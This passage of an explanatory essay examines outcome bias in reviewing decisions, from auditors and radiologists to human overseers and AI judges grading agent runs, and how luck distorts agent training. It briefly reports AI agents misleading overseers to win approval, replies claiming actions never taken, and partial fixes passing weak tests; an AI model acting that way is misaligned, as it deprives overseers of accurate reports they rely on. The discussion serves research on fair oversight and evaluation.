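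Some refusals are valuable. An action with these stakes is worth approving if its risk of failure is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Suppose the 200 proposals only looked alike, and 160 had a 2% risk while the other 40 had a 17% risk. The average is still 5%, but an overseer who can recognise the 40 dangerous ones should refuse them.

| Overseer | Approvals | Average failures | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
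| Approves everything | 200 | 10 | 90 |
| Refuses 100 at random | 100 | 5 | 45 |
| Refuses 40 at random | 160 | 8 | 72 |
| Refuses the 40 dangerous ones | 160 | 3.2 | 124.8 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overseer who refuses everything ranks first when we count failures. The skilled overseer also ranks above the one who refuses 40 proposals at random, although both approve equally often. A failure count can therefore be used to compare overseers who refuse at about the same rate and see similar proposals, but it is misleading when their refusal rates differ.

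### Financial auditors who approve and who doubt

Financial auditors have worked under a similar arrangement for much longer than overseers of AI. An auditor examines a company's accounts and either accepts them or investigates further. If the company later collapses, investors may sue the auditor, and a court that knows about the collapse must decide whether the audit was careless.

Duh and Lin (2010), in *Outcome Knowledge, Experience, and Judges’ Evaluation of Audit Quality*, ran an experiment with real judges in Taiwan. Judges who knew the auditor's client had failed rated the audit lower, though the effect was weaker among those with more experience on the bench.

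A collapse is some evidence of a bad audit, so a lower rating is not necessarily an error. In *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, Peecher and Piercey (2008) therefore tested whether people lower their opinion by too much. They used Bayes' rule and each person's own prior beliefs to calculate how likely negligence should seem after the bad outcome, then compared this with the person's actual judgment. People were too harsh when the calculated probability of negligence was low and too lenient when it was high. The researchers call the excessive leniency *reverse outcome bias*. They had predicted both errors from an established finding that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller.

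In *Judging Auditor Negligence*, Grenier, Peecher and Piercey (2007) found that people tend to judge too harshly when the chance of negligence is below about 40%, and too leniently when it is above that. The physician whose patient died had an 18% chance of having been careless, so on these findings people would probably judge that physician too harshly. The one who gave a patient a drug listed as an allergy on her chart had an 85% chance, so people might well be too lenient. Grenier and colleagues also found that most methods of reducing outcome bias made people rely less on outcomes in every case, which helped innocent auditors but made people even more lenient towards negligent ones. Their new method reduced both errors if evaluators used it early enough. If reviewers of AI overseers behave the same way, just telling them to give results less weight will protect some overseers who deserve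 blame.

Auditors need *professional scepticism*, an attitude of doubt towards the accounts, to find *misstatements*, which are errors or fraud in them. But most accounts are sound, so most justified investigations find nothing. In *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer ran a survey and an experiment with auditors who had several years' experience, and 26% of those in the experiment had never detected a material misstatement. Each investigation also takes time and can annoy the client.

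In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2016), Brazel, Jackson and colleagues had audit supervisors evaluate a staff member who had investigated a suspicious item. The staff member's reasoning and actions were the same in every version, but supervisors gave lower evaluations when the investigation found no misstatement. Staff who had consulted their superiors were rated higher overall, but the gap remained, even when the evaluators themselves had approved the investigation, according to a research summary by IFAC, the international federation of accountants. Auditors in the field expected their superiors to evaluate staff this way.

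One possible cause is that a fruitless investigation puts the team over budget. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) published a replication, *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, which shares the earlier study's main title. They tested whether supervisors would be more willing to accept the overrun if a note in the budget file attributed it to justified scepticism. They found the original effect in three studies, and the note did not reduce it in any of them.

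Marshall, Mullis and colleagues interpret the gap differently. In two experiments with practising auditors, they separated the decision to investigate from its result and from the budget overrun. Auditors who found a misstatement again got higher evaluations than those who did not. But Marshall and colleagues say supervisors were rewarding the discovery and did not penalise auditors for finding nothing or for going over budget.

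The disagreement matters because an auditor deciding whether to investigate will compare finding nothing with never having looked. If Marshall and colleagues are right, looking is still the better choice. However, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer point out that audit firms rank staff to decide on raises and promotions. In a ranking, rewarding the lucky investigator lowers the rank of an unlucky one who did the same work.

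Rewarding auditors for justified but fruitless scepticism can backfire. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer told 112 auditors that they had recently carried out such an investigation and received either a good or a mediocre evaluation for it. The auditors then reviewed accounts in which sales were growing while other figures, such as the number of customers, were falling. Those with the good evaluation were less likely to pursue the discrepancy. According to NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021), they felt they had been lucky and chose not to take the risk again. In a later experiment with 71 accounting students, those told that their supervisor consistently supported such investigations became more likely to notice and pursue warning signs. Experienced staff may take longer to convince, because the students had not yet worked for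 supervisors who taught them otherwise.

Overseers of AI agents can face pressure to refuse or to approve. If their managers count failures, refusing is the safe choice, because nobody sees what a refused action would have achieved. If managers count delays, approving is safer, because an overseer who stops an agent to investigate and finds nothing is in the same position as the sceptical auditor. Both predictions are based on how people in other professions behave, and an organisation that counts both failures and delays cannot assume that the two pressures will balance.

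### Radiologists who overrule an AI

Medicine is a closer comparison, because some radiologists already use AI systems whose findings they can accept or reject. Few malpractice cases about such decisions have reached a verdict, so researchers have used mock jurors.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people. In one of its two cases, a radiologist misses bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The versions differed in whether the radiologist used AI, whether the AI found the bleeding, and whether jurors learned how often the AI made mistakes.

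Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a March 2026 follow-up with 282 participants. In every scenario, the AI found the bleeding and the radiologist overruled it. The radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, in half of the scenarios, and both before and after in the other half. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* gives the exact percentages.

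| Experiment | What the jurors read | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| 2025 | The AI missed the bleeding too | 50% |
| 2025 | The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | 33% |
| 2025 | The AI found the bleeding | nearly 75% |
| 2026 | The AI found it, and the radiologist looked once | 74.7% |
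| 2026 | The AI found it, and the radiologist looked twice | 52.9% |

These experiments show how people treat someone who disagreed with an AI that turned out to be right. They do not measure outcome bias, because the patient suffered harm in every version. Some of the harshness may be reasonable. Suppose 5% of scans show bleeding, and the AI flags 90% of those and 10% of the others. A flag then raises the chance of bleeding from 5% to 32%, so a radiologist who ignores it takes a much bigger risk than one who has no AI.

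But with the same figures, 95 of every 140 flags are false alarms, and a radiologist who correctly overrules them spares 95 patients further tests. Those patients don't sue, so no jury hears about them. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says radiologists have reason not to disagree with AI because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". Patients then go through anxiety and unnecessary follow-up. The unseen results here come from overruling a warning, whereas in the example of the 200 proposals they came from refusing an action. In both cases the auditor sees the harm from letting something pass but misses the harm from being too cautious.

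Looking twice made a difference of about 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points. Jurors apparently give radiologists credit for making an independent judgment before seeing the AI's result, even when that judgment was wrong. The experiment did not test whether looking twice makes radiologists more accurate, so a hospital could adopt the practice for legal protection without helping any patients.

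People also judge doctors by whether they followed AI advice on treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults, and *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Americans, Germans and German physicians. Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants then rated how reasonable the doctor's choice was on a scale from 1 to 7.

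When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated doctors who accepted it at 5.45 and doctors who rejected it at 4.74. When it recommended the unusual dose, the ratings were nearly equal, at 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting. Averaged across the four versions, ratings were about 0.42 points higher when doctors followed the AI and about 0.29 points higher when they gave the standard dose. The Americans therefore gave agreement with the AI at least as much weight as ordinary medical practice. The German physicians, who resemble the experts that German courts appoint, were more lenient overall but showed a similar gap, rating doctors who accepted standard advice at 6.03 and those who rejected it at 5.31.

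An overseer who learns of such attitudes has a reason to agree with whatever an AI recommends. This would be especially harmful where one AI model advises a human on whether to approve another model's actions, since the human is there to catch the adviser's mistakes. This is again an inference from medicine.

### Studies of people who oversee AI

Nobody seems to have published a version of the bypass experiment for this job, in which reviewers grade a person's approval of an AI agent's action and only the result differs. In the nearest study, *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), one participant handed a risky investment decision to another, who could decide personally or leave it to an algorithm. The first participant then rewarded or penalised the second, either before or after learning how the investment had done. Results strongly influenced the rewards and penalties, whether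 the second participant or the algorithm had made the decision.

However, knowing that the evaluator would see the result did not make the people deciding more cautious. They took about as much risk and used the algorithm about as often. This counts against the idea that judging overseers by results must make them defensive. An experiment with small sums may not reproduce the worry of someone whose job depends on an evaluation, and the auditors in Brazel and Jackson's study did expect results to affect their evaluations. But until somebody tests real overseers, we can only guess how much their behaviour would change, if at all.

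*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* describes four studies of machines that let a human take control, such as self-driving cars. People blamed the human more for the machine's mistakes if this option existed, even when the human had no time to use it. An overseer with two seconds to press a stop button might therefore get much of the blame that belongs to the system's designers.

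An overseer's real choice can also be narrower than it looks. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated drone through ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible responses, but for some participants an AI system reduced the choice to four, two or one. Someone with only one response to select approved it in name only. A reviewer who knows only that "the overseer approved" cannot tell this person from one who rejected five alternatives.

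### What a fair audit records

The most important entry is again a forecast written in advance. An overseer's forecast includes the chance of failure, the value of a success or failure, and the decision. A note such as "Approved, 5% risk, gain 1, loss 10" lets a reviewer separate two kinds of mistake. If an overseer approves an action after putting its risk at 20%, the decision is bad by their own figures, because this gain and loss justify approval only when the risk is below about 9%. If they wrote 2%, the decision is consistent with their figures, but they may have misjudged the risk.

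An overseer should record a forecast before seeing an AI adviser's recommendation and another afterwards. The first shows whether the overseer has any independent judgment to contribute. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the same order and suggests requiring a written reason for agreeing with the AI as well as for disagreeing. Agreeing is less work when only disagreement requires an explanation.

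The record should also preserve what the overseer saw, including the agent's explanation of its action. Under MONA, an agent can still earn approval by misleading the overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting it argue for its actions could make this more likely. If the explanation left out a danger that the overseer could not have discovered, the fault lies with the agent or the people who built the display. A reviewer would also need to know which options were available and how long the overseer had. Someone who handles 200 proposals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which a reviewer who spends an afternoon on one file can easily forget.

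Refusals need the same entries as approvals, and the auditor should examine the two separately. 

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which seeing an AI recommendation made people more inclined to answer yes without changing their overall performance. Experts were as susceptible as novices. Overall accuracy can hide such a shift. Suppose two overseers each see 100 good proposals and 100 bad ones. One approves 80 of the good and 20 of the bad, and the other approves 90 of the good and 30 of the bad. Both are right 80% of the time, but the second approves 50% more bad proposals.

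An auditor can check *calibration*, that is, whether actions given a 5% risk fail about 5% of the time. Over 200 such approvals, anything from 4 to 16 failures would be unremarkable, so this check needs the long records described earlier. But calibration alone is not enough. Among the 200 mixed proposals, an overseer who writes "5%" every time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who correctly writes "2%" for 160 of them and "17%" for the rest. Only the second can tell which 40 to refuse, and that ability is worth 34.8 units. The auditor should therefore also check whether actions given higher risks fail more often.

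Neither check covers refusals, because the refused actions never happened. If an overseer refuses 40 proposals as too dangerous when their true risk is only 2%, the organisation loses about 31 units without anyone noticing. A second overseer can grade a sample of refusals without knowing the first one's decision, as in an outcome-blind review, but both overseers may overestimate the same risks.

For AI agents, the auditor can often do better by running some of the refused actions in a copy of the system where they can do no damage. Suppose the auditor picks 20 of the 40 at random. If the risk is really 17%, the chance that all 20 succeed is about 2%. If the risk is 2%, that chance is about 67%. Twenty successes would therefore be strong evidence that the overseer is too cautious, provided the copy contains the same dangers as the real system.

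## Auditing the actions of AI agents

Running an agent in a copy of the system gives the auditor a record of what it did. Agents produce far more records than people have time to read, so another AI model, known as a *judge*, often grades them. By then, automatic tests have usually shown whether the agent succeeded, and many evaluation systems give the judge the result by default.

### What a verdict does to the scores

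Yan and colleagues measured the effect of telling a judge the verdict. Their agents had to write a test for a known bug in a piece of software that nobody had fixed yet. A useful test fails while the bug is present, passes once the real fix is in place, and keeps failing after an unrelated change. Of 1,255 runs, 208 produced such a test. The judge, an open model with 32 billion parameters, rated five aspects of the agent's work from 1 to 5. It rated the runs under four conditions:

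| What the judge read | Discrimination |
|---|---|
| The record of the run | 0.728 |
| The record and the real fix | 0.744 |
| The record without the tools' output | 0.718 |
| The record and the verdict on the finished test | 0.831 |

*Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen useful test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen useless one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The verdict showed whether the finished test ran on the unfixed software and whether it failed there, as it should. Adding the verdict was the only one of the three changes to the evidence that made a clear difference.

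The verdict evidently affected the judge's scores, but this is not outcome bias in the strict sense, because the verdict was informative. All 208 useful tests were among the 722 that ran and failed. The other 533 runs could not have produced a useful test, and a test that won't run is usually poor work, not bad luck. The 722 also included 514 useless tests, so there were 1,047 useless results in all. Ranking the runs by this verdict alone would give a discrimination of

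(533 + 514/2) / 1,047 ≈ 0.755

This is higher than the judge achieved by reading the whole record. If the judge had ranked the 533 hopeless runs last and, among the rest, ranked useful tests above useless ones 66% of the time, it would have reached 0.831. Sensible use of the verdict could therefore explain the entire rise.

The rise is still a problem for anyone who wants a separate measure of how well the agent worked, because a process score that partly repeats the verdict adds little for a team that already has the verdict. When Yan and colleagues predicted useful tests from the verdict and the cost of each run, adding the blind judge's score improved discrimination by 0.050. The informed judge's score improved it by almost the same amount, 0.056, although the informed judge looked much better on its own.

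A process score helps most when comparing runs with the same verdict. Among the 722 tests that ran and failed, 42% of those with above-median scores were useful, compared with 17% of the rest. Yan and colleagues also found 46 pairs of runs in which the same agent attempted the same task and got the same verdict, but only one of the two tests was useful. The blind judge scored the useful test higher in 26 pairs, the useless one higher in 9, and both equally in 11.

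Simple counts can replace much of this judgment. Once the prediction included eight counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran a test, the blind judge's score added only 0.020. Four smaller judges added little even without the counts. A team can log such counts easily, and they stay the same whether or not the team knows the final verdict.

### Testing a judge for outcome bias

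The matched-file test described earlier can also check a judge for outcome bias. Suppose an agent changes a database with a tool whose manual gives a 5% risk of failure that nobody can predict or reduce. The test uses three copies of the agent's record, one ending with the change completed, one ending with lost data and one stopping before the result. If the judge accepts the 5% figure and has the rest of the agent's information, it should give all three copies the same grade.

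Models are easier to test this way than people. A person may remember the first grade and repeat it, but a model can grade each copy of a record in a fresh session. The tester still needs many different records, because a hundred grades of one record show only how the model reacts to that case.

A related experiment in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested whether judges detect bad reasoning behind a correct answer. The judges were seven ordinary language models and eight *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They compared two correct answers to a maths or science question. In the altered version, the better answer had broken reasoning but the same correct conclusion. The typical decision model lowered its probability of preferring that answer by 0.83, so it clearly detected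 the flaw.

This is encouraging but doesn't rule out outcome bias. Both answers were correct, so outcome bias could not have favoured either. A harder test would pair bad reasoning that reached the right answer with good reasoning that failed through bad luck.

In the same experiments, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone. A log that ends in lost data may also contain alarmed messages, and a judge could react to their tone instead of the loss. Matched records should therefore use equally neutral language for the good and bad endings.

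### Results the judge learned in training

Hiding the result from an AI judge does not help if the judge learned it in training. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models American economic data for particular months and asked for hypotheses about where the market was heading. It then compared how often each model predicted a fall when given data from crisis months, such as those of late 2008, and from calm years.

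Adding only the date significantly widened this gap in all six models of the 2026 generation, by about 24 percentage points in a version of Qwen3.6. When Jia attached false dates, five and a half years from the true ones, the models' pessimism tended to follow the false date instead of the data. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap between crisis and calm months was about 50 points larger when Jia sorted the answers by false date than by true date.

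These models were making predictions, not grading decisions. But a model that reviews a bank's lending from early 2008 could draw on the same knowledge and treat the crash as obvious. Telling it to forget may not help, since Jia cites earlier studies in which such instructions failed. Removing the dates is worth trying, although some models can infer the year from the economic data.

The safest cases are private decisions and events too recent for the model to have learned about. Jia found that models' working knowledge of the market often ended up to eight months before the published end date of their training data. In one model it ended a month after that date, so reviewers who rely on published dates should leave a margin. Reviewers can also swap dates, as Jia did, to check a judge. If its grade changes when only the year on the file changes, and the year should be irrelevant, the judge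 is probably using what it knows about that year.

Many public tests of coding agents have a similar weakness because they use old bugs whose fixes are online. A judge may remember the correct fix and treat an agent's reasonable first guess as an obvious mistake. In Yan and colleagues' study, showing the judge the fix made little difference to how well it distinguished good actions from bad ones, but it could still have made the judge grade all of them more harshly.

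### Consequences and luck

Later events can also help a judge grade an action fairly, because they may reveal what the action was for. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* with a decision model called Jev, which scored another agent's actions during training. The tasks came from ALFWorld, which involves household jobs such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, and WebShop, which involves finding and buying a product that meets a description.

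Jev received either the record up to an action or the whole record, with any explicit statement of success removed. It then either estimated the probability that the agent would complete the task after this action or judged whether the action had made a useful contribution. The question about contribution came with the warning that "Later failure does not erase earlier useful progress" and that later success does not make a needless detour useful.

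The training method added Jev's scores to the ordinary reward for success. The table shows how often the small trained agent then completed its tasks:

| What Jev saw | What Jev was asked | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (rewards for success only) | – | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| The record up to the action | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| The record up to the action | Did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
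| The whole record | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| The whole record | Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Seeing the whole record helped most when Jev was asked about the action's contribution. When asked about success, it tended to give every action in a run a similar score, because the later steps already suggested whether the run would succeed. Actions that achieved part of the task scored only 0.05 higher on average than actions that changed nothing. When Jev was asked about contribution, the difference was 0.36.

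The drop from 79.0% to 69.3% on ALFWorld resembles the damage that hindsight bias can do. Jev was supposed to estimate the chance of success after each action. Showing it what followed made the estimates less useful for training on ALFWorld but did no harm on WebShop.

Scores that Jev gave without seeing later events accounted for about 6 of the 10 points gained on ALFWorld. The further gain from hindsight is less certain. Liu and colleagues tested each trained agent three times, but the published margins don't show how much results would vary if they repeated the training. They also took the figures for ordinary rewards from another team's paper.

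In one household run, the agent had to heat a mug before putting it in a cabinet, but it put the mug away cold, then took it out, heated it and put it back. When Jev was given only the record up to each action, it scored the premature placement at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. With the whole record, it scored them at 0.60 and 0.76. The later steps made the purpose of the microwave clear, but an agent that understood the instruction could have worked this out at the time, so hindsight was correcting Jev's poor understanding of the task.

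Judging each action by whether it helped can be unfair to a good decision that had bad luck, just as judging the whole task by its outcome can. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a mug is in the cupboard and a 30% chance that it is in the drawer. Opening the cupboard first is the better choice, even if the mug turns out to be in the drawer. But a judge asked which action helped would favour opening the drawer, because the question measures only the result of that step.

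Liu and colleagues varied what Jev was shown and asked, but not how much luck the tasks involved. Searching for objects or products probably involves some luck, but much of what matters in these tasks is predictable, such as the need to heat a mug before putting it away. The results therefore support using hindsight to trace predictable consequences, but they do not show that a judge with hindsight would grade fairly when the same good action often fails by chance.

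A reviewer can separate the two by asking whether the agent could reasonably have predicted the later event. If so, the event may expose a mistake, but otherwise it should not affect the grade. Approval-based training avoids the problem by fixing the score before any later events, but it also gives up the hindsight that helped Jev.

### Lucky successes

An agent can also succeed after working badly. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal et al., 2026) examined 1,136 runs in which coding agents had fixed a software bug and passed the tests, and classified 122 of them (10.7%) as such "lucky passes".

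Their method compares each run with several other successful runs on the same task:

1. Label every action as exploring, changing the code, checking the work or general organisation.
2. Merge at least five successful runs into a map of routes that worked.
3. Score the new run from 0 to 100, mainly on how much of a successful route it covered and whether its steps came in a sensible order.
4. Call a successful run lucky if it scores below 47.

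Every successful run gets 10 points for passing, so a lucky run has fewer than 37 points for its process. The researchers sorted the 122 runs into five groups:

| What the agent did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated weak attempts until one worked | 42 | 34.4% |
| Made a partial fix that the tests did not catch | 41 | 33.6% |
| Made a quick fix without checking it | 19 | 15.6% |
| Took an unusual but valid route | 15 | 12.3% |
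| Explored far too much | 5 | 4.1% |

The label "lucky" is therefore misleading for some of these runs. The 15 agents that took a valid but unusual route may have worked well, and without them the share falls to 9.4%. The 41 partial fixes were lucky only in that the tests had gaps, and would pass the same tests again. A low score means that an agent worked in a disorderly way or differently from successful agents, but it doesn't measure the chance that the agent would have failed.

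The map also contains only successful runs. If most agents skip the same important check and still succeed, skipping it will look normal. Adding more successful runs would not reveal the danger, just as reading only the files of patients who died would not reveal which habits caused their deaths.

Even with these problems, the classification can help distinguish models with similar pass rates. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 87.9% of its attempts, and only 0.5% of those passes were lucky. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3%, but 18.7% of those passes were lucky. A team choosing between them might want to read some of the successful runs before trusting either model with irreversible changes.

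*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a lucky-pass rate of 21.2% on office, travel and other everyday tasks. It defines a lucky pass differently, so comparing this rate with the earlier one does not show that luck is twice as common in one kind of work. A judge scores every step on whether it served the goal, avoided waste, used the available information and checked intermediate results. A run counts as a reliable pass only if it scores at least 0.75 for its result and 0.60 for its process.

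One agent got a perfect score for its result but only 0.38 for its process because it spent eight steps on irrelevant searches before finding the answer. The searches may well have been poor work, but the judge's scoring guide was written with access to a reference solution, and a search can look more pointless to someone who already knows where the answer was. A reviewer should check what the agent knew when it chose each search.

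Repeating the task measures luck more directly. Wu and colleagues gave every agent three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.4% of the text-based tasks at least once, but only 46.7% all three times. On about 30% of the tasks, its results were mixed, so a single attempt could have made it look either capable or incapable. Passing also required meeting the process requirement, so the variation comes partly from how well the agent worked and not only from whether it finished.

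### Faults that do not reach the result

Sometimes neither the result nor the agent's final message shows that anything went wrong. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, created such cases with a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handled requests perfectly, and a program then inserted one fault into copies of its runs. In one copy, the agent refunds a customer without checking eligibility. If the customer is entitled to a full refund, they receive the right amount and the same reply as in the original run.

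Mohammadi had a judge read only the customer's request and the final reply in 100 perfect runs and 300 faulty ones. In 200 of the faulty runs, the fault left the reply unchanged, so these were lucky successes whose cause was known exactly. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type of fault, although nothing it read could have revealed the fault.

But the judge flagged the perfect versions just as often as the faulty ones. It flagged 13 of the 17 perfect runs that ended in a full refund, so it was reacting to refunds in general and could not detect the missing check. The useful measure is the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of perfect versions flagged, which here was zero. A smaller judge had the same problem to an extreme degree, flagging 397 of all 400 runs.

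The same model did much better when it was given every step and told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 perfect runs. The instruction also mattered. In a later experiment, the model was given every step but asked only about the reply, and the difference between its flag rates on faulty and perfect runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points.

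Even when the judge checked the agent's steps, it missed most of the invented statements in the agent's replies. In 50 runs, the reply included one of four invented statements, such as a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. The judge caught one of these statements in all 8 runs where it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs combined. An organisation may need a separate check that every claim in the final message matches something the agent did.

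The inserted faults were also easier to find than an agent's own mistakes. Mohammadi let a model handle 60 requests, and a set of fixed rules identified 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. The step-checking judge, which had performed perfectly on the inserted faults, caught 6 of these. The judge that read only the reply caught 11, but it also flagged 18 of the other 47 runs, while the step-checking judge flagged 4.

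### What luck does in training

These grading errors affect the agent's behaviour because training teaches it to repeat actions that received a high reward. Suppose one action succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. If the agent tries each once, the better action looks better 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5), the worse one looks better 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5), and they tie the other 50%.

More trials help, but slowly:

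| Trials of each action | Better action ahead | Tie | Worse action ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 59% | 16% | 25% |
| 100 | 91% | 2% | 7% |

After ten trials of each action, the worse one is ahead slightly more often than after one trial of each, because there are fewer ties. It takes about 140 trials of each for the better action to be ahead 95% of the time.

Training can still work because rewards need to be right only on average. If the agent tries both actions equally often, the average success rate is 55%, with the better action 5 points above that and the worse one 5 points below. But a single result is 45 points above average for a success or 55 below for a failure. Luck is about ten times as large as the 5-point difference the agent has to learn, but it cancels out over many attempts. Correcting the rewards for known luck would reduce the number of attempts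 needed.

Long tasks add another problem because ordinary rewards for success give every action in a run the same credit, as Liu and colleagues point out. A successful run therefore also reinforces any careless choice in it. Averaging over many runs can correct this if the careless choice causes enough failures for the agent to learn from them.

Training agents on outcomes does not work for rare disasters. Suppose skipping a backup check saves one minute but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying data that would take a million minutes to rebuild. Skipping the check loses ten minutes on average to save one. Each agent in Liu and colleagues' experiments trained on 150 rounds of 16 tasks, with eight attempts at each task, or 19,200 attempts. If an agent skipped the check in all of them, there would be an 83% chance that nothing went wrong and its training contained only evidence in favour of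 skipping.

Some training methods also obscure the size of a disaster. The method that Liu and colleagues used for outcome rewards divides them by their standard deviation among attempts at the same task. If seven attempts earn the same reward and one ends in disaster, the disaster scores about −2.5 whether it wasted ten minutes or a million minutes. If four attempts save a minute by skipping the check, four do not, and nothing else differs, the ones that skipped it score about +0.9. The penalty for a disaster is therefore less than three times the size of the reward for saving a minute.

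Developers can make rare failures more common in a test copy and adjust for the increase when they calculate the rewards. They can also reward the agent for making a check, whatever the outcome. But they then need to know in advance which checks matter, and a long list of compulsory checks could teach an agent to waste time.

Developers often use a simpler training method, in which agents imitate successful runs. Selecting runs by success alone removes little carelessness. In the example of the careful and careless physicians, 10% of all decisions were careless, as were about 9% of those that ended well. A model that imitates only the successful decisions would learn nearly as much carelessness as one that imitates all of them.

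Wu and colleagues tested whether selecting by process works better. They trained three models on 5,000 successful runs chosen at random, and trained fresh copies on 5,000 successful runs with high process scores. The table shows how many of 229 tasks each model passed at least once in three attempts, and its average score for results alone:

| Model | Passed, random runs | Passed, selected runs | Result score, random runs | Result score, selected runs |
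|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34 | 44 | 0.326 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3-30B | 57 | 73 | 0.479 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 67 | 86 | 0.551 | 0.637 |

The gains in passes overstate the benefit, because passing required a good process score as well as a good result, and the same grading method had selected the training runs. The result scores are a better guide, and they rose by 0.08 to 0.09 in all three models. Choosing better examples therefore seems to have improved the work itself, not only how it looked to the judge. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing lucky runs, because the selected runs could also have been clearer or more efficient examples to copy.

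### How people blame an AI

People who grade AI agents may react differently to a bad result than they would if a person had caused it. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked 513 Americans about a potato grower called Jarvis who uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a man, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or does not. Then either a rainy season dilutes the fertiliser and nobody falls ill, or a dry season leaves many people with serious health problems.

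The weather is a matter of luck, so it should not affect how much blame Jarvis deserves for using the fertiliser. When the man or the company did not know about the pollution, people blamed them more if others fell ill, which is the usual outcome bias, but blamed the robot less. People also blamed the robot less than the man or the company after the same harm.

The evidence for this reversal is suggestive. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed about 5% of the time for the robot that knew about the pollution, and about 8% of the time for the robot that did not. Only about 43 people read each version, and all of them read about the same fertiliser. The evidence is stronger that the outcome affected blame differently depending on who had acted. People's views may also have changed since 2021, because many more people now use AI systems.

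Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm makes people look for a human to hold responsible. They did not ask participants whom else they blamed, so this remains a guess. If they are right, a disaster could lead reviewers to excuse an agent's poor decision and judge its overseer too harshly.

Outcome bias could also distort training. Stuart and Kneer warn that if people's blame serves as feedback, a robot that takes a dangerous risk may receive a milder penalty when somebody gets hurt than when nobody does. Collecting the ratings before the raters know the result would prevent this.

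## Setting rewards and penalties when results are partly luck

Ratings from people who don't yet know the result can show how good a decision was, but they don't settle what should happen to the person who made it. A review may have to answer four separate questions:

- Was the decision good?
- Is the person competent?
- Is the person to blame?
- What should follow?

Suppose Marta and Paul have each put off a brake check for a year, knowing it was due. Their brakes fail on the same morning. Marta's car rolls to a stop in an empty street, while Paul's hits a pedestrian and kills her. Their decisions were equally bad. They also seem equally competent, because a reviewer already knows what each of them did and the death reveals nothing more about Paul. Philosophers have argued for 50 years about whether Paul is more to blame. The consequences for the two drivers should differ in at least one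 way, because the dead woman's family needs compensation and nobody needs any from Marta. If a review form has room for only one rating, the reviewer may grade Paul's decision lower than Marta's just because there is a family to compensate.

### The problem of moral luck

The dispute about Paul is an example of *moral luck*. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the phrase in 1976, expecting it to sound like a contradiction, and Thomas Nagel replied with a paper of the same name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes the problem, which comes down to four statements:

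1. People deserve blame only for what they can control.
2. The results of an action depend partly on things that nobody involved can control.
3. Therefore, two people who differ only in their results deserve the same blame.
4. But we blame people more when they cause harm, and this seems right.

Each statement is plausible, but they can't all be true.

Nagel argues in *Moral Luck* that judging people partly by results is more than a passing emotional reaction, because we can say beforehand how our verdict will depend on the result. A parent who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while still racing up the stairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if not. Nagel accepts that we can also judge a choice by what the person knew at the time, but thinks this is only part of the moral verdict. The Russian officers who led a revolt against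 the tsar in 1825 would have been heroes if they had won, but because they lost, they bore some responsibility for the terrible punishments of the troops who followed them.

Nagel suggests that blame for negligence seems to depend on the product of fault and harm, so a faultless driver deserves no blame, however bad the accident. Taken literally, the formula also implies that Marta deserves no blame, because she caused no harm, but Nagel thinks a negligent driver who harms no one deserves a little.

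Even if we stop blaming people for results, luck still affects whom we blame, because it affects people's characters and the situations they face. Someone who became an officer in a Nazi concentration camp might have lived harmlessly if the Nazis had never come to power. If people deserve blame only for what they fully control, it is hard to find anything they deserve blame for.

### Ways out

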